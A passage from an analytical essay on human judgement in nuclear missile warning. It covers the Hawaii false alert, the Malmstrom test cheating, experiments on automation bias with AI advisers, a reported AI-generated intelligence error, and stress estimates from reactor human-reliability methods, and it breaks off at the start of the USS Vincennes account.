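The always/never dilemma is largely an argument about these two risks. The phrase comes from Peter Feaver, who studies civil-military relations at Duke University. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) starts with deterrence. An enemy that believes a clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. This is the "always" side of the dilemma, and it is why the United States spends enormous sums on communications that can survive an attack and trains every level of command to have options ready under any conditions.

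Much of the equipment serves the "never" side. Sensors inside a warhead block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin and altitude changes that a real attack would involve. Code locks make a stolen weapon useless. But Feaver explains that a measure that helps one side can weaken the other. A president who lets junior commanders fire on their own authority makes a surprise attack on Washington pointless, but also makes it more likely that someone confused in battle will fire by mistake.

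Like other safeguards against mistaken launch, operator scepticism can weaken deterrence, because an enemy who thought that many crews would hesitate over a valid order would have less to fear from them. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that political authorities have demanded forces that are always "able and willing" to strike. The willingness has to come from the crews, so armed forces have good reason to select and train people who comply.

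That reasoning is strongest for the missile crews, who never see the sensor data, and much weaker for warning officers, whose job includes doubt. But warning officers belong to the same hierarchy. Chatham House describes a conformity bias in such workplaces, where people tend to follow superiors without asking whether an instruction is sound. It cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a surprising number of participants kept obeying even when they believed they were hurting someone.

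Feaver wants subordinates to do what they are supposed to do, "no more and no less", and also to use appropriate judgement. It is hard to train one person to do both. He still thinks the human element is worth keeping. He told the senators that engineers could have built a launch system without people decades ago, but that every generation of leaders has considered the idea foolhardy.

### One message, heard differently

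Even if operators' threshold were right on average, the outcome would still depend on who was on duty. The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 is an unusually clear example, because several people heard the same message at the same moment. It happened outside nuclear command and control. A state emergency agency sent the alert to the public, and the US military's Pacific Command already knew that there was no missile.

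*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) sets out what investigators at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had learned by the end of that month. The night supervisor had decided to run a surprise drill at the 8 a.m. shift change because responding well would be difficult then. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift and was not in the room. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. It opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also included the sentence "this is not a drill".

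Three warning officers heard the message over a speakerphone. Two understood that it was an exercise. The third, who was sitting at the alert terminal, later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the template for a live alert and clicked "yes" on the confirmation prompt, which had the same wording for tests and live alerts. The alert went out at 8:07, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it over the same channels.

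The state's own investigators counted more witnesses, finding that five others had handled the message correctly, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. No rule required a second officer to approve the alert. Both inquiries agree that only one person took the message for a real attack, and McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would therefore have prevented the alert.

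Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert, Top Administrator Resigns* (2018) reports that the agency had already run 26 internal drills for a missile alert, so base rates strongly favoured a drill. An officer who kept that in mind would at least have asked the colleagues beside him what they had heard. However, investigators could not establish how many of those drills this officer had attended, so he may have had less experience to draw on.

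The state's investigators largely blamed the employee for his mistake. They found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before, in a fire test and a tsunami test. He had been a "source of concern" for more than ten years, and several colleagues were uncomfortable working with him. But Toby Clairmont, who resigned as the agency's executive officer, told Civil Beat that the employee had been set up for failure. The recording contradicted itself, the agency was about 25 per cent short of staff, and it had not properly trained people on the new warning system.

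Both explanations are probably true. The confused message made a mistake possible, and only one listener made it. Wiley was cautious about the officer's account because the officer had refused to speak to the FCC. But the commission's final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, accepted that he had believed in the threat. If so, he had taken in different evidence from his colleagues, and they differed before any question of a threshold arose.

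Hawaii is an extreme case, but disagreement among competent people is normal. Chatham House calls random variation in judgement "noise", as when judges hand down sentences ranging from a month to several years for the same crime. The time of day can also affect decisions, so one officer's judgement may vary from shift to shift. A warning centre could have both noise and bias, which pushes everyone's judgement in the same direction.

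### What reliability screening tests for

The US military screens the people who work with nuclear weapons, mainly through the Personnel Reliability Program. The scheme is meant to ensure the safety and security of the nuclear deterrent, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). It covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Another 36,464 Air Force security personnel came under a separate scheme for people who carry firearms.

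According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a certifying official reads the candidate's security investigation, personnel file and health records, checks their qualifications for the post, and interviews them. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in certain command and control posts may also face random polygraph examinations. The official and others must then keep those selected under "frequent and consistent" observation. GAO lists problems that can lead someone to lose their certification, including illness, mental and personality disorders, debts or unexplained wealth, crime, sexual harassment, misuse of drugs or alcohol, and breaches of security.

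These checks are valuable because they should catch people who are unwell, open to blackmail or plainly untrustworthy. But none of them tests how a candidate responds to an ambiguous warning. An interviewer may form a view of somebody's judgement without learning whether that person would report a doubtful alarm at 5 per cent confidence or only at 50. The Hawaii officer, a state employee outside this programme, was known to have trouble telling drills from real events, but he might still have had a clean record on every item in GAO's list.

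The programme has also missed some of the problems it does try to catch. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed cheating among missile launch officers at Malmstrom, a base in Montana. Air Force secretary Deborah Lee James and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the service's nuclear forces, gave the results of the investigation that March in *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Four officers were at the centre of a ring that shared answers to monthly proficiency tests by text message, including a photograph of a classified answer. The main inquiry reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79, some against officers who knew about the cheating and had not reported it. Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so about two in five were involved in some way.

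The evidence on their phones went back to November 2011. The ring went undetected for two years despite the observation that the programme requires. Investigators found it by chance when they searched three officers' phones during a drug inquiry.

Wilson said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so crews felt they had to get 100. When almost the entire missile force retook the exam, 95.6 per cent of 472 officers passed. *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that this was in line with past results. The scandal is therefore weak evidence that the officers were incompetent, and it does not show how they would have treated a doubtful launch order.

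The cheating at Malmstrom is better evidence about conformity. Instructors at the training base had "conditioned" students to expect help on tests, according to the investigation report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Once at Malmstrom, many officers went along with their colleagues' cheating or kept quiet about it. Wilson blamed commanders who tried to eliminate all human error through constant testing and inspection, which left crews afraid that any mistake could end their careers. Feaver describes a similar "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions push subordinates into workarounds that their superiors don't know about. People who hide small mistakes are unlikely to be the first to say that an official warning looks wrong.

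Reviews that the defence secretary ordered in 2014 also criticised the screening. According to GAO, they found that the programmes were too complex and that intrusive inspections led units to focus on the next inspection rather than on whether their people were reliable. The Pentagon has since simplified the rules and told inspectors to rely less on auditing records.

Chatham House mentions a more direct test, the "noise audit", in which an organisation has many people judge the same case separately and then compares their answers. A warning centre could give every officer the same set of simulated alarms. The set would have to include simulated attacks as well as false alarms, because otherwise officers who dismiss every alarm would score highest.

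### A mixed pool of operators

A few weak operators can dominate the risk. Suppose that 80 per cent of operators would pass on a false alarm as genuine 5 per cent of the time, and that the other 20 per cent would do so 60 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones and the known cases don't supply them. The average for the invented pool is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16

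If the weaker fifth of operators forwarded 60 per cent of false alarms and the rest forwarded 5 per cent, operators overall would forward 16 per cent, and the weaker fifth would account for three quarters of those failures. An inspector who met a typical officer would see only the 5 per cent rate and be reassured.

The risk also builds up over repeated alarms. If a different operator, picked at random, faces each false alarm, the chance that operators stop ten in a row is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 per cent. The hypothetical sensor described earlier would produce ten serious false alarms in about 27 years.

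Finding the weaker operators would help more than improving the good ones. If better screening removed half of the weaker group, the chance of stopping all ten alarms would rise from 17 to about 31 per cent. If training instead cut the stronger group's failure rate from 5 per cent to 1, the chance would rise only to about 25 per cent. In Hawaii, colleagues had worried about the operator for years, and a spokesman for the agency later conceded that "there probably should have been actions taken".

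Even if screening worked perfectly and every operator were as good as the stronger group, the chance of stopping ten alarms in a row would be only about 60 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require each operator to fail no more than about once in 1,000 alarms, and a screening programme could show that someone was that reliable only by testing them on thousands of realistic alarms. Failing to stop an alarm would not by itself mean war, since commanders and leaders might still reject the warning, or wait.

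The calculation also treats failure rates as fixed, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that they vary. A 5 per cent failure rate is plausible in peacetime, when almost every alarm is false and operators know it. In the crisis example, an alarm is real 91 per cent of the time. An operator who has no evidence except the alarm, and who considers a false report no worse than a miss, should report every alarm. The best operators would then report the same false alarms as the worst, without making any error of judgement.

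## Whether people resist a machine's recommendation

Petrov's computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating, but he reported a false alarm anyway. Many people in experiments instead show automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. An operator with this bias would report false alarms as real attacks. The reverse mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's correct advice in favour of one's own judgement, which would lead an operator to dismiss warnings of a real attack.

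### Wrong alarms and wrong silences

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define an error of commission as adopting a machine's wrong output without examining it, and an error of omission as overlooking a problem because the machine failed to flag it. An operator who confirms a false alarm because the computer raised it makes an error of commission. An operator who misses a real attack because the screen is blank, despite other reports pointing to one, makes an error of omission.

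Scepticism about alarms does not prevent errors of omission, because an officer who distrusts every alarm can still assume that no alarm means no attack. The main experiments with military scenarios measure only errors of commission, so they show how people respond to a false alarm but not how they respond when a sensor misses an attack.

Both biases have contributed to deaths in real operations. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, and killed three people. The Patriot's automated tracking and identification systems made mistakes, and the crews' established practice was to leave the automatic settings on. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that algorithm aversion played a part in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat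 system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

### Why a better machine can be harder to catch out

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort, and people who have never found the machine in error have little reason to keep checking. They also get no practice in recognising its mistakes, whereas Petrov had plenty from debugging Oko.

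Operators may check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, which can cancel much of the benefit of better engineering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives ten wrong warnings in every 1,000, and that its operators, who are used to mistakes, catch eight of them and let two through. A better system gives only two wrong warnings in 1,000, but its operators have almost stopped checking and catch one in five, so on average 1.6 get through. The better system gives 80% fewer wrong warnings, but the number that reach the next level falls by only 20%.

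The operators of the better system are not necessarily being foolish, because giving way to a good machine is often the right policy. Imagine a crisis in which an attack is as likely as not. A machine judges such situations correctly 99 per cent of the time, and an operator working separately from it judges them correctly 90 per cent of the time. The machine reports an attack, and the operator's own reading is that there is none. The machine's report favours an attack by 99 to 1 and the operator's reading counts against one by 9 to 1, so the odds of an attack are

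99 ÷ 9 = 11 to 1

or about 92 per cent. An operator who only wants to be right as often as possible should defer every time. This would not be automation bias, since the machine's accuracy warrants the trust, but the operator would then catch none of the machine's errors.

An operator could be right to reject the machine's warning for two reasons. Acting on a false alarm may be more than 11 times as bad as missing a real attack, in which case a 92 per cent chance of attack is not enough to act on. Or an attack may have been unlikely to begin with. If the chance beforehand was 1 in 1,000, the same disagreement between operator and machine leaves only about a 1 per cent chance that the attack is real. A single wrong decision to follow a machine is therefore poor evidence of bias. Researchers need to know how accurate the machine was, how accurate the person was alone, and how bad each kind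 of mistake would have been.

### What AI does in missile warning

Ordinary warning software is enough to cause automation bias, and it is still unclear from public evidence whether any of that software now uses machine learning. In 2026 Kahn and colleagues listed nuclear command and control among the areas into which militaries are integrating algorithms, along with logistics, maintenance and target recognition, but they did not describe a specific system that assesses missile warnings. Researchers worry that algorithms could be used to analyse early-warning data, estimate how likely an attack is, and recommend how to respond.

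There is firmer evidence about conventional warfare. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data with machine learning, to find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in an American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes, which had once taken hours or days. A similar change in a warning centre would leave far fewer people to notice an error, and less time for them to notice it.

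### An experiment modelled on Petrov's situation

In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis on AI in nuclear command and control, 113 people faced roughly the situation Petrov did. They had 105 seconds for each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators like those an officer might see. Participants estimated how likely North Korea was to launch, then decided whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

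Some participants saw only the indicators. Others also received a risk assessment that drew on the same 25 indicators and supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the experimenter actually controlled it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so those who received assessments could judge their accuracy. One group received four sound assessments, while another received three sound ones and one that rated a plainly low-risk situation as highly dangerous.

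The test came in the fifth crisis, when the indicators did not look alarming but the adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

| What participants had to go on | Launched a strike |
|---|---|
| Indicators only | 8.8% |
| Indicators and an adviser that had always been right | 31.4% |
| Indicators and an adviser that had failed once | 9.1% |

Bad advice from a machine with a perfect record more than tripled the launch rate, and one earlier failure removed almost the whole effect.

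These percentages are consistent with three launches in a group of 34 people, 11 in a group of 35 and four in a group of 44, which add up to 113 people. With groups this small, the true effect of the apparently reliable adviser could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The rates for participants without advice and those who had seen the failure were nearly identical, but the data are also compatible with a true difference of ten points between them.

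Participants also had little evidence to justify their trust. A crude way to estimate reliability from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That puts an adviser with four successes out of four at 5 ÷ 6, or 83 per cent, and one with three out of four at 4 ÷ 6, or 67 per cent. This difference is modest compared with the large difference in participants' behaviour. But the one failure was very informative because the adviser made the same kind of mistake in the test, so participants who had seen it had learned what to look out for.

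The thesis has other weaknesses, most of which its author acknowledges. It had not been peer reviewed by a journal when the author summarised it. About two thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same bad advice from a person, so participants may have been following a confident adviser with a good record, whether human or machine. The thesis tested only one crisis. Participants had to decide, as a national leader would, whether to strike first, whereas Petrov only had to report his assessment of an alarm. Some may also have been more willing to launch in a survey than any real official would be.

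The effect in a real warning centre could be larger or smaller. Officers with millions of lives at stake would probably try harder than survey participants, and might be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under much greater stress and have far more data than anyone could check by hand. They might also have worked with the system for years without seeing it fail, while the participants had used theirs for four rounds.

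### Friend or enemy

Two larger experiments used a simpler task. In a study published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

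The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. They also randomised whether the advice was right, so supposedly well-tested advisers were wrong about half the time, as often as the others. Participants were most likely to change their answer when the advice came from a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to change it for an algorithm than for a human.

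Horowitz and Kahn focused on how reliance varied with people's background in AI, which they measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

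The curve is suggestive, but it measures reliance rather than error, so a participant who changed a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as one who did the reverse. The upper end is also based on few people. The average score on the index was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 participants got both knowledge questions fully right. The curve gives some reason to worry about operators who have had only a short introduction to AI, but it would be risky to conclude that AI experts are the best people to put in a warning centre.

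Kahn and colleagues then gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

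The percentages look low because they include rounds in which the AI's advice was right and could not have misled anyone. This follows from the number of trials. Each of the 702 members of the public had five easy rounds, with AI advice in about four out of nine, which makes roughly 1,560 trials, close to the actual total of 1,592. For rounds with wrong advice only, the adjusted error rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

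Even these figures include people whose first answer was already wrong. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, wrong advice overturned a correct answer around 11 per cent of the time for cadets and 35 per cent for the public. But 52 per cent is barely better than chance on a question with two options, and someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's. Part of what looks like automation bias in the public may therefore have been reasonable.

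The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues coded 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct advice, and concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These are again shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice. Since the advice was right in only about half of those rounds, the figures would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. More probably, the count includes participants who had already given the correct answer and so had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets follow wrong advice less often, but very weak evidence of how often anyone refuses good advice.

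That is a serious gap for nuclear warning, where refusing good advice can mean missing an attack. Cadets who rarely changed their minds for any reason would also have had a low rate of automation bias. The cadets may have been more discriminating than that, since they changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting the tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, so the result also shows that an official assurance of testing can sway careful people.

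### What training can be credited with

The West Point result is encouraging for efforts to train operators out of automation bias. The academy teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they seem to have learned some caution. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly tended to agree.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the cadets to make fewer errors. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The cadets and the public also differed in more than education. The public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. The cadets still made fewer errors after the statistical model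 adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. None of those factors, including background in AI, predicted errors by itself. So if something at West Point did protect the cadets, it was not simply that they knew more about AI.

The thesis experiment is better evidence about training in one respect, because it varied whether participants saw the machine fail. Those who had seen a failure launched less than a third as often as those who had not. Operators could get the same experience cheaply in a simulator.

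However, the experiment tested only whether people rejected a false warning. It did not include a final crisis in which the machine was right and the attack was hard to see in the indicators. Someone who has watched a machine fail may become better at spotting its errors or may stop listening to it, and either would produce the same low launch rate. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a system after a failure even if it was normally very reliable. To show that a training programme is useful, its designers would need evidence that operators catch more false alarms without also dismissing more real attacks.

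The lesson may not last, either. The participants saw the failure minutes before the test, but an operator may go years between serious false alarms. Regular simulated failures could refresh it, but an operator might mistake a simulation for a real attack, as the officer in Hawaii did during a drill. Operators trained on one kind of fault also might not recognise another.

### Advice to kill, and advice in a hurry

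Higher stakes do not seem to make people reliably sceptical. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked participants to tell enemy combatants from civilians in briefly shown images and decide, in a simulation, whether to kill the people shown. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy dropped substantially. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

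These participants gave way much more often than the people judging aircraft in the easy rounds, most likely because they had no way of checking. The aircraft were visible next to a guide to their features, but the images of targets had already disappeared. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, too, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Warning officers may be in a similar position to Holbrook's participants in the first minutes after an alarm, before radar can confirm it, though Petrov could look at the picture from the sensors.

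Advice can also influence people who do not fully accept it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose an operator would estimate the chance of an attack at 10 per cent from the raw data, and the machine's estimate is 90 per cent. With a weight of 0.5, the operator's final estimate is 50 per cent. If their threshold for reporting an attack is 40 per cent, they will now report one, while believing they have allowed for the machine's faults.

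According to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average. General practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved 54 per cent of the way. The participants who launched in the thesis experiment probably moved further. Participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent, and the machine's estimate was 67 per cent. Someone who would have said 20 per cent unaided would have had to move 87 per cent of the way towards the machine's estimate to reach 61 per cent.

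Rosbach and colleagues also tested whether time pressure makes people more compliant. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the pathologists repeated the task with an AI's estimates in front of them. Both times, they had a time limit for half the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct assessment because of its wrong advice. Reviews of other medical fields have found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

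The time limit made these reversals worse, though not more frequent, because the pathologists relied more on the AI and ended up further from the right answer. Pathologists who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided judgement relied on it less.

Other experiments have found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people depended more on automation when they had to hurry, and a 2022 study in which they depended on it less. A person in a hurry may accept the machine's answer to save effort, or may not have time to read it. The effect may therefore depend on whether following the advice is quicker than ignoring it. In missile warning it usually would be, because the alarm arrives with an assessment and disproving it takes work. The thesis experiment cannot show the effect of time pressure, because everyone had the same 105 seconds.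 None of these experiments reproduced the fear that a real warning of nuclear attack would cause.

### The report on the Chinese ship

The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how an intelligence report containing an AI error circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military started planning a response.

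The claim was false. According to *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an Indian Express article that retells CNN's findings, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship, giving it classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report, which one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". Armed service members were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake.

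According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that there is no information about what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. It is also unclear why officials looked again. Someone may have had doubts, or a routine review may have caught the mistake. The story rests on CNN's anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. The remark about a war is one source's opinion, since nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

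If the account is right, the analyst probably made an error of commission by accepting the chatbot's interpretation without checking it against the manifest. The officers who received the report had a document in the standard format, and officials seem to have discovered only on closer inspection that a chatbot had helped to produce it. People cannot apply their scepticism about machines to a claim if they do not know that a machine produced it. Using AI to write up the findings may have done as much damage as using it to interpret the evidence, because the write-up made a chatbot's guess look like an ordinary analyst's conclusion.

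The conditions for a repeat are in place. More than 1.3 million people in the US defence department used its GenAI.mil platform within five months, according to TechRadar. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and officials said AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. The West Point cadets, who were about 22, did better than others their age, but nobody has compared them with older officers.

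Officials had time to examine the evidence about the ship because they controlled when the operation would begin. An American missile-warning team has about three minutes to judge an alarm. AI could mislead that team even if the warning system doesn't use it, because officers judge an alarm partly by how likely they already think an attack is, and intelligence reports shape that belief. Suppose a chatbot's mistake in a report about an adversary's preparations persuades them that the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000. With the hypothetical sensor described earlier, they would then think an alarm 91 per cent likely to be real, when the true figure is 9 per cent. They could make this error without any automation bias in how they weigh the alarm itself.

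## What extreme stress does to judgement

An officer who receives a report of incoming nuclear missiles has a few minutes to judge it, and may believe that their family is about to die. No experiment can recreate these conditions, so researchers rely on laboratory studies of much milder fear, engineers' estimates of error in reactor control rooms, simulations, and disasters such as the 1988 shooting down of an airliner by the American cruiser USS Vincennes.

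### How stress changes a decision

The best-supported effect is narrowed attention. Frightened people concentrate on whatever seems most important and notice less of everything else. In a 1971 experiment, Gershon Weltman and colleagues put volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were on a simulated dive to 60 feet, although the pressure never changed. The volunteers did as well as a control group on a task in the centre of their vision, but missed more lights at the edge. A frightened warning officer might similarly concentrate on the alarm and miss evidence that it is false.

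Stress also makes people consider fewer options. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave students problems to solve on a computer and threatened some with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the choices, and they looked through the choices less systematically. A warning officer who did the same might think only of confirming or dismissing the alarm, and forget that he or she could pass it on with a low confidence rating.

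People under stress tend to fall back on what they have practised, and the laboratory evidence for this is reasonably good. This tendency can help or hurt. An officer who has drilled a sequence of equipment checks will probably still carry them out when frightened, but one who has mostly drilled passing on attack warnings quickly will probably do that instead.

Under extreme stress, people may interpret ambiguous data to fit the threat they expect. This is the most worrying effect for nuclear warning, and the one with the weakest evidence. Research on confirmation bias shows that calm people do this too, but the claim that extreme fear makes it much worse rests largely on accident investigations, where investigators knew the outcome and had to infer what people had been thinking.

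Researchers know the direction of extreme stress's effects on judgement better than their size. A student who fears an electric shock in an experiment knows it will soon be over. Warning officers might do far worse than such volunteers, or they might be calmer than outsiders imagine, because they watch missile launches on every shift. How frightened they are also depends on whether they believe the alarm. An officer who assumes it is false has little reason to panic, so stress is likely to be worst in a crisis, when an attack seems plausible and doubt is already hardest to justify.

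### Putting numbers on stress

Nuclear reactor safety engineers have built tables to estimate how often operators will make mistakes. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they completed in 1983. Swain had begun the work at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, largely to study errors in assembling nuclear weapons.

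THERP gives the probability that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event as 100 per cent within the first minute, 10 per cent within 20 minutes, 1 per cent within half an hour and 0.1 per cent within an hour. An American missile-warning team has about three minutes. If its task were as hard as diagnosing a reactor fault, its failure rate would be between 10 and 100 per cent.

THERP takes a lot of training to use, so Idaho National Laboratory developed a simpler method, SPAR-H, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst starts with a basic error probability, 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, and multiplies it by a number for each condition that makes errors more or less likely. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, explain where the numbers came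 from. These are some of the ones for diagnosis:

| Condition | Multiplier | Error probability if everything else is normal |
|---|---|---|
| High stress | 2 | 2% |
| Extreme stress | 5 | 5% |
| Barely adequate time | 10 | 10% |
| Inadequate time | none | 100% |
| Little experience or training | 10 | 10% |
| A lot of experience or training | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Missing or misleading displays | 50 | 50% |

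For an officer with ordinary training who is under extreme stress and has barely enough time, the calculation is

0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.5

or a 50 per cent chance of a wrong diagnosis. If officers failed to stop false alarms that often, they would stop ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. In these tables a shortage of time does more damage than fear.

The 50 per cent figure is a rough estimate. THERP's handbook warns that data on extreme stress are scarce, because such research is difficult and raises ethical problems, and that performance varies widely. The two methods also disagree about diagnosis under extreme stress. THERP gives an error probability of 25 per cent, five times SPAR-H's figure, although SPAR-H's designers took most of their numbers from THERP. Where they had no data, they relied on expert judgement. In 1995 they multiplied the error rate by 10 for a crew that worked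 badly together, but in a later version they multiplied it by only 2.

Multiplying the factors together is also questionable. A poorly trained officer in the same situation would have an error probability of 0.01 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 5, or 500 per cent. SPAR-H has a correction formula for such cases, which reduces the figure to about 83 per cent, but an impossible result suggests that the multipliers do not really describe how the conditions combine. Lack of time is itself stressful, so an analyst who multiplies by both factors may count the same problem twice. The NRC's newer method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), avoids this double counting by treating "time pressure and stress" as one of 20 factors. The NRC has also compiled research data on each factor, with a separate table on their combined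 effects.

A more basic objection is that missile warning is a different job. Boring and Blackman cite guidance that analysts should check their estimates against the plant's own history. The public history of missile warning suggests that an error rate of 50 per cent is too high, at least in peacetime. A false alarm that gets past the warning teams leaves a record even if no war follows, and only six events reached a threat assessment conference in the period with public figures. In the mid-1970s, only one of about thirty Soviet command centres obeyed a false alert order, an error rate of about 3 per cent. But those officers were probably not under extreme stress, so the record is weak evidence of how they would have performed in a crisis.

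The tables also group all wrong diagnoses together as errors, so they cannot show whether a frightened officer would be more likely to confirm a false alarm, as the crew of the Vincennes did, or to dismiss a real one.

### How the Vincennes shot down an airliner

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it. They hit the airliner eight nautical miles away and killed all 290 people on board, according to *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655*.

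Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed it in an endorsement published with the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Most of what follows comes from Crowe's review.

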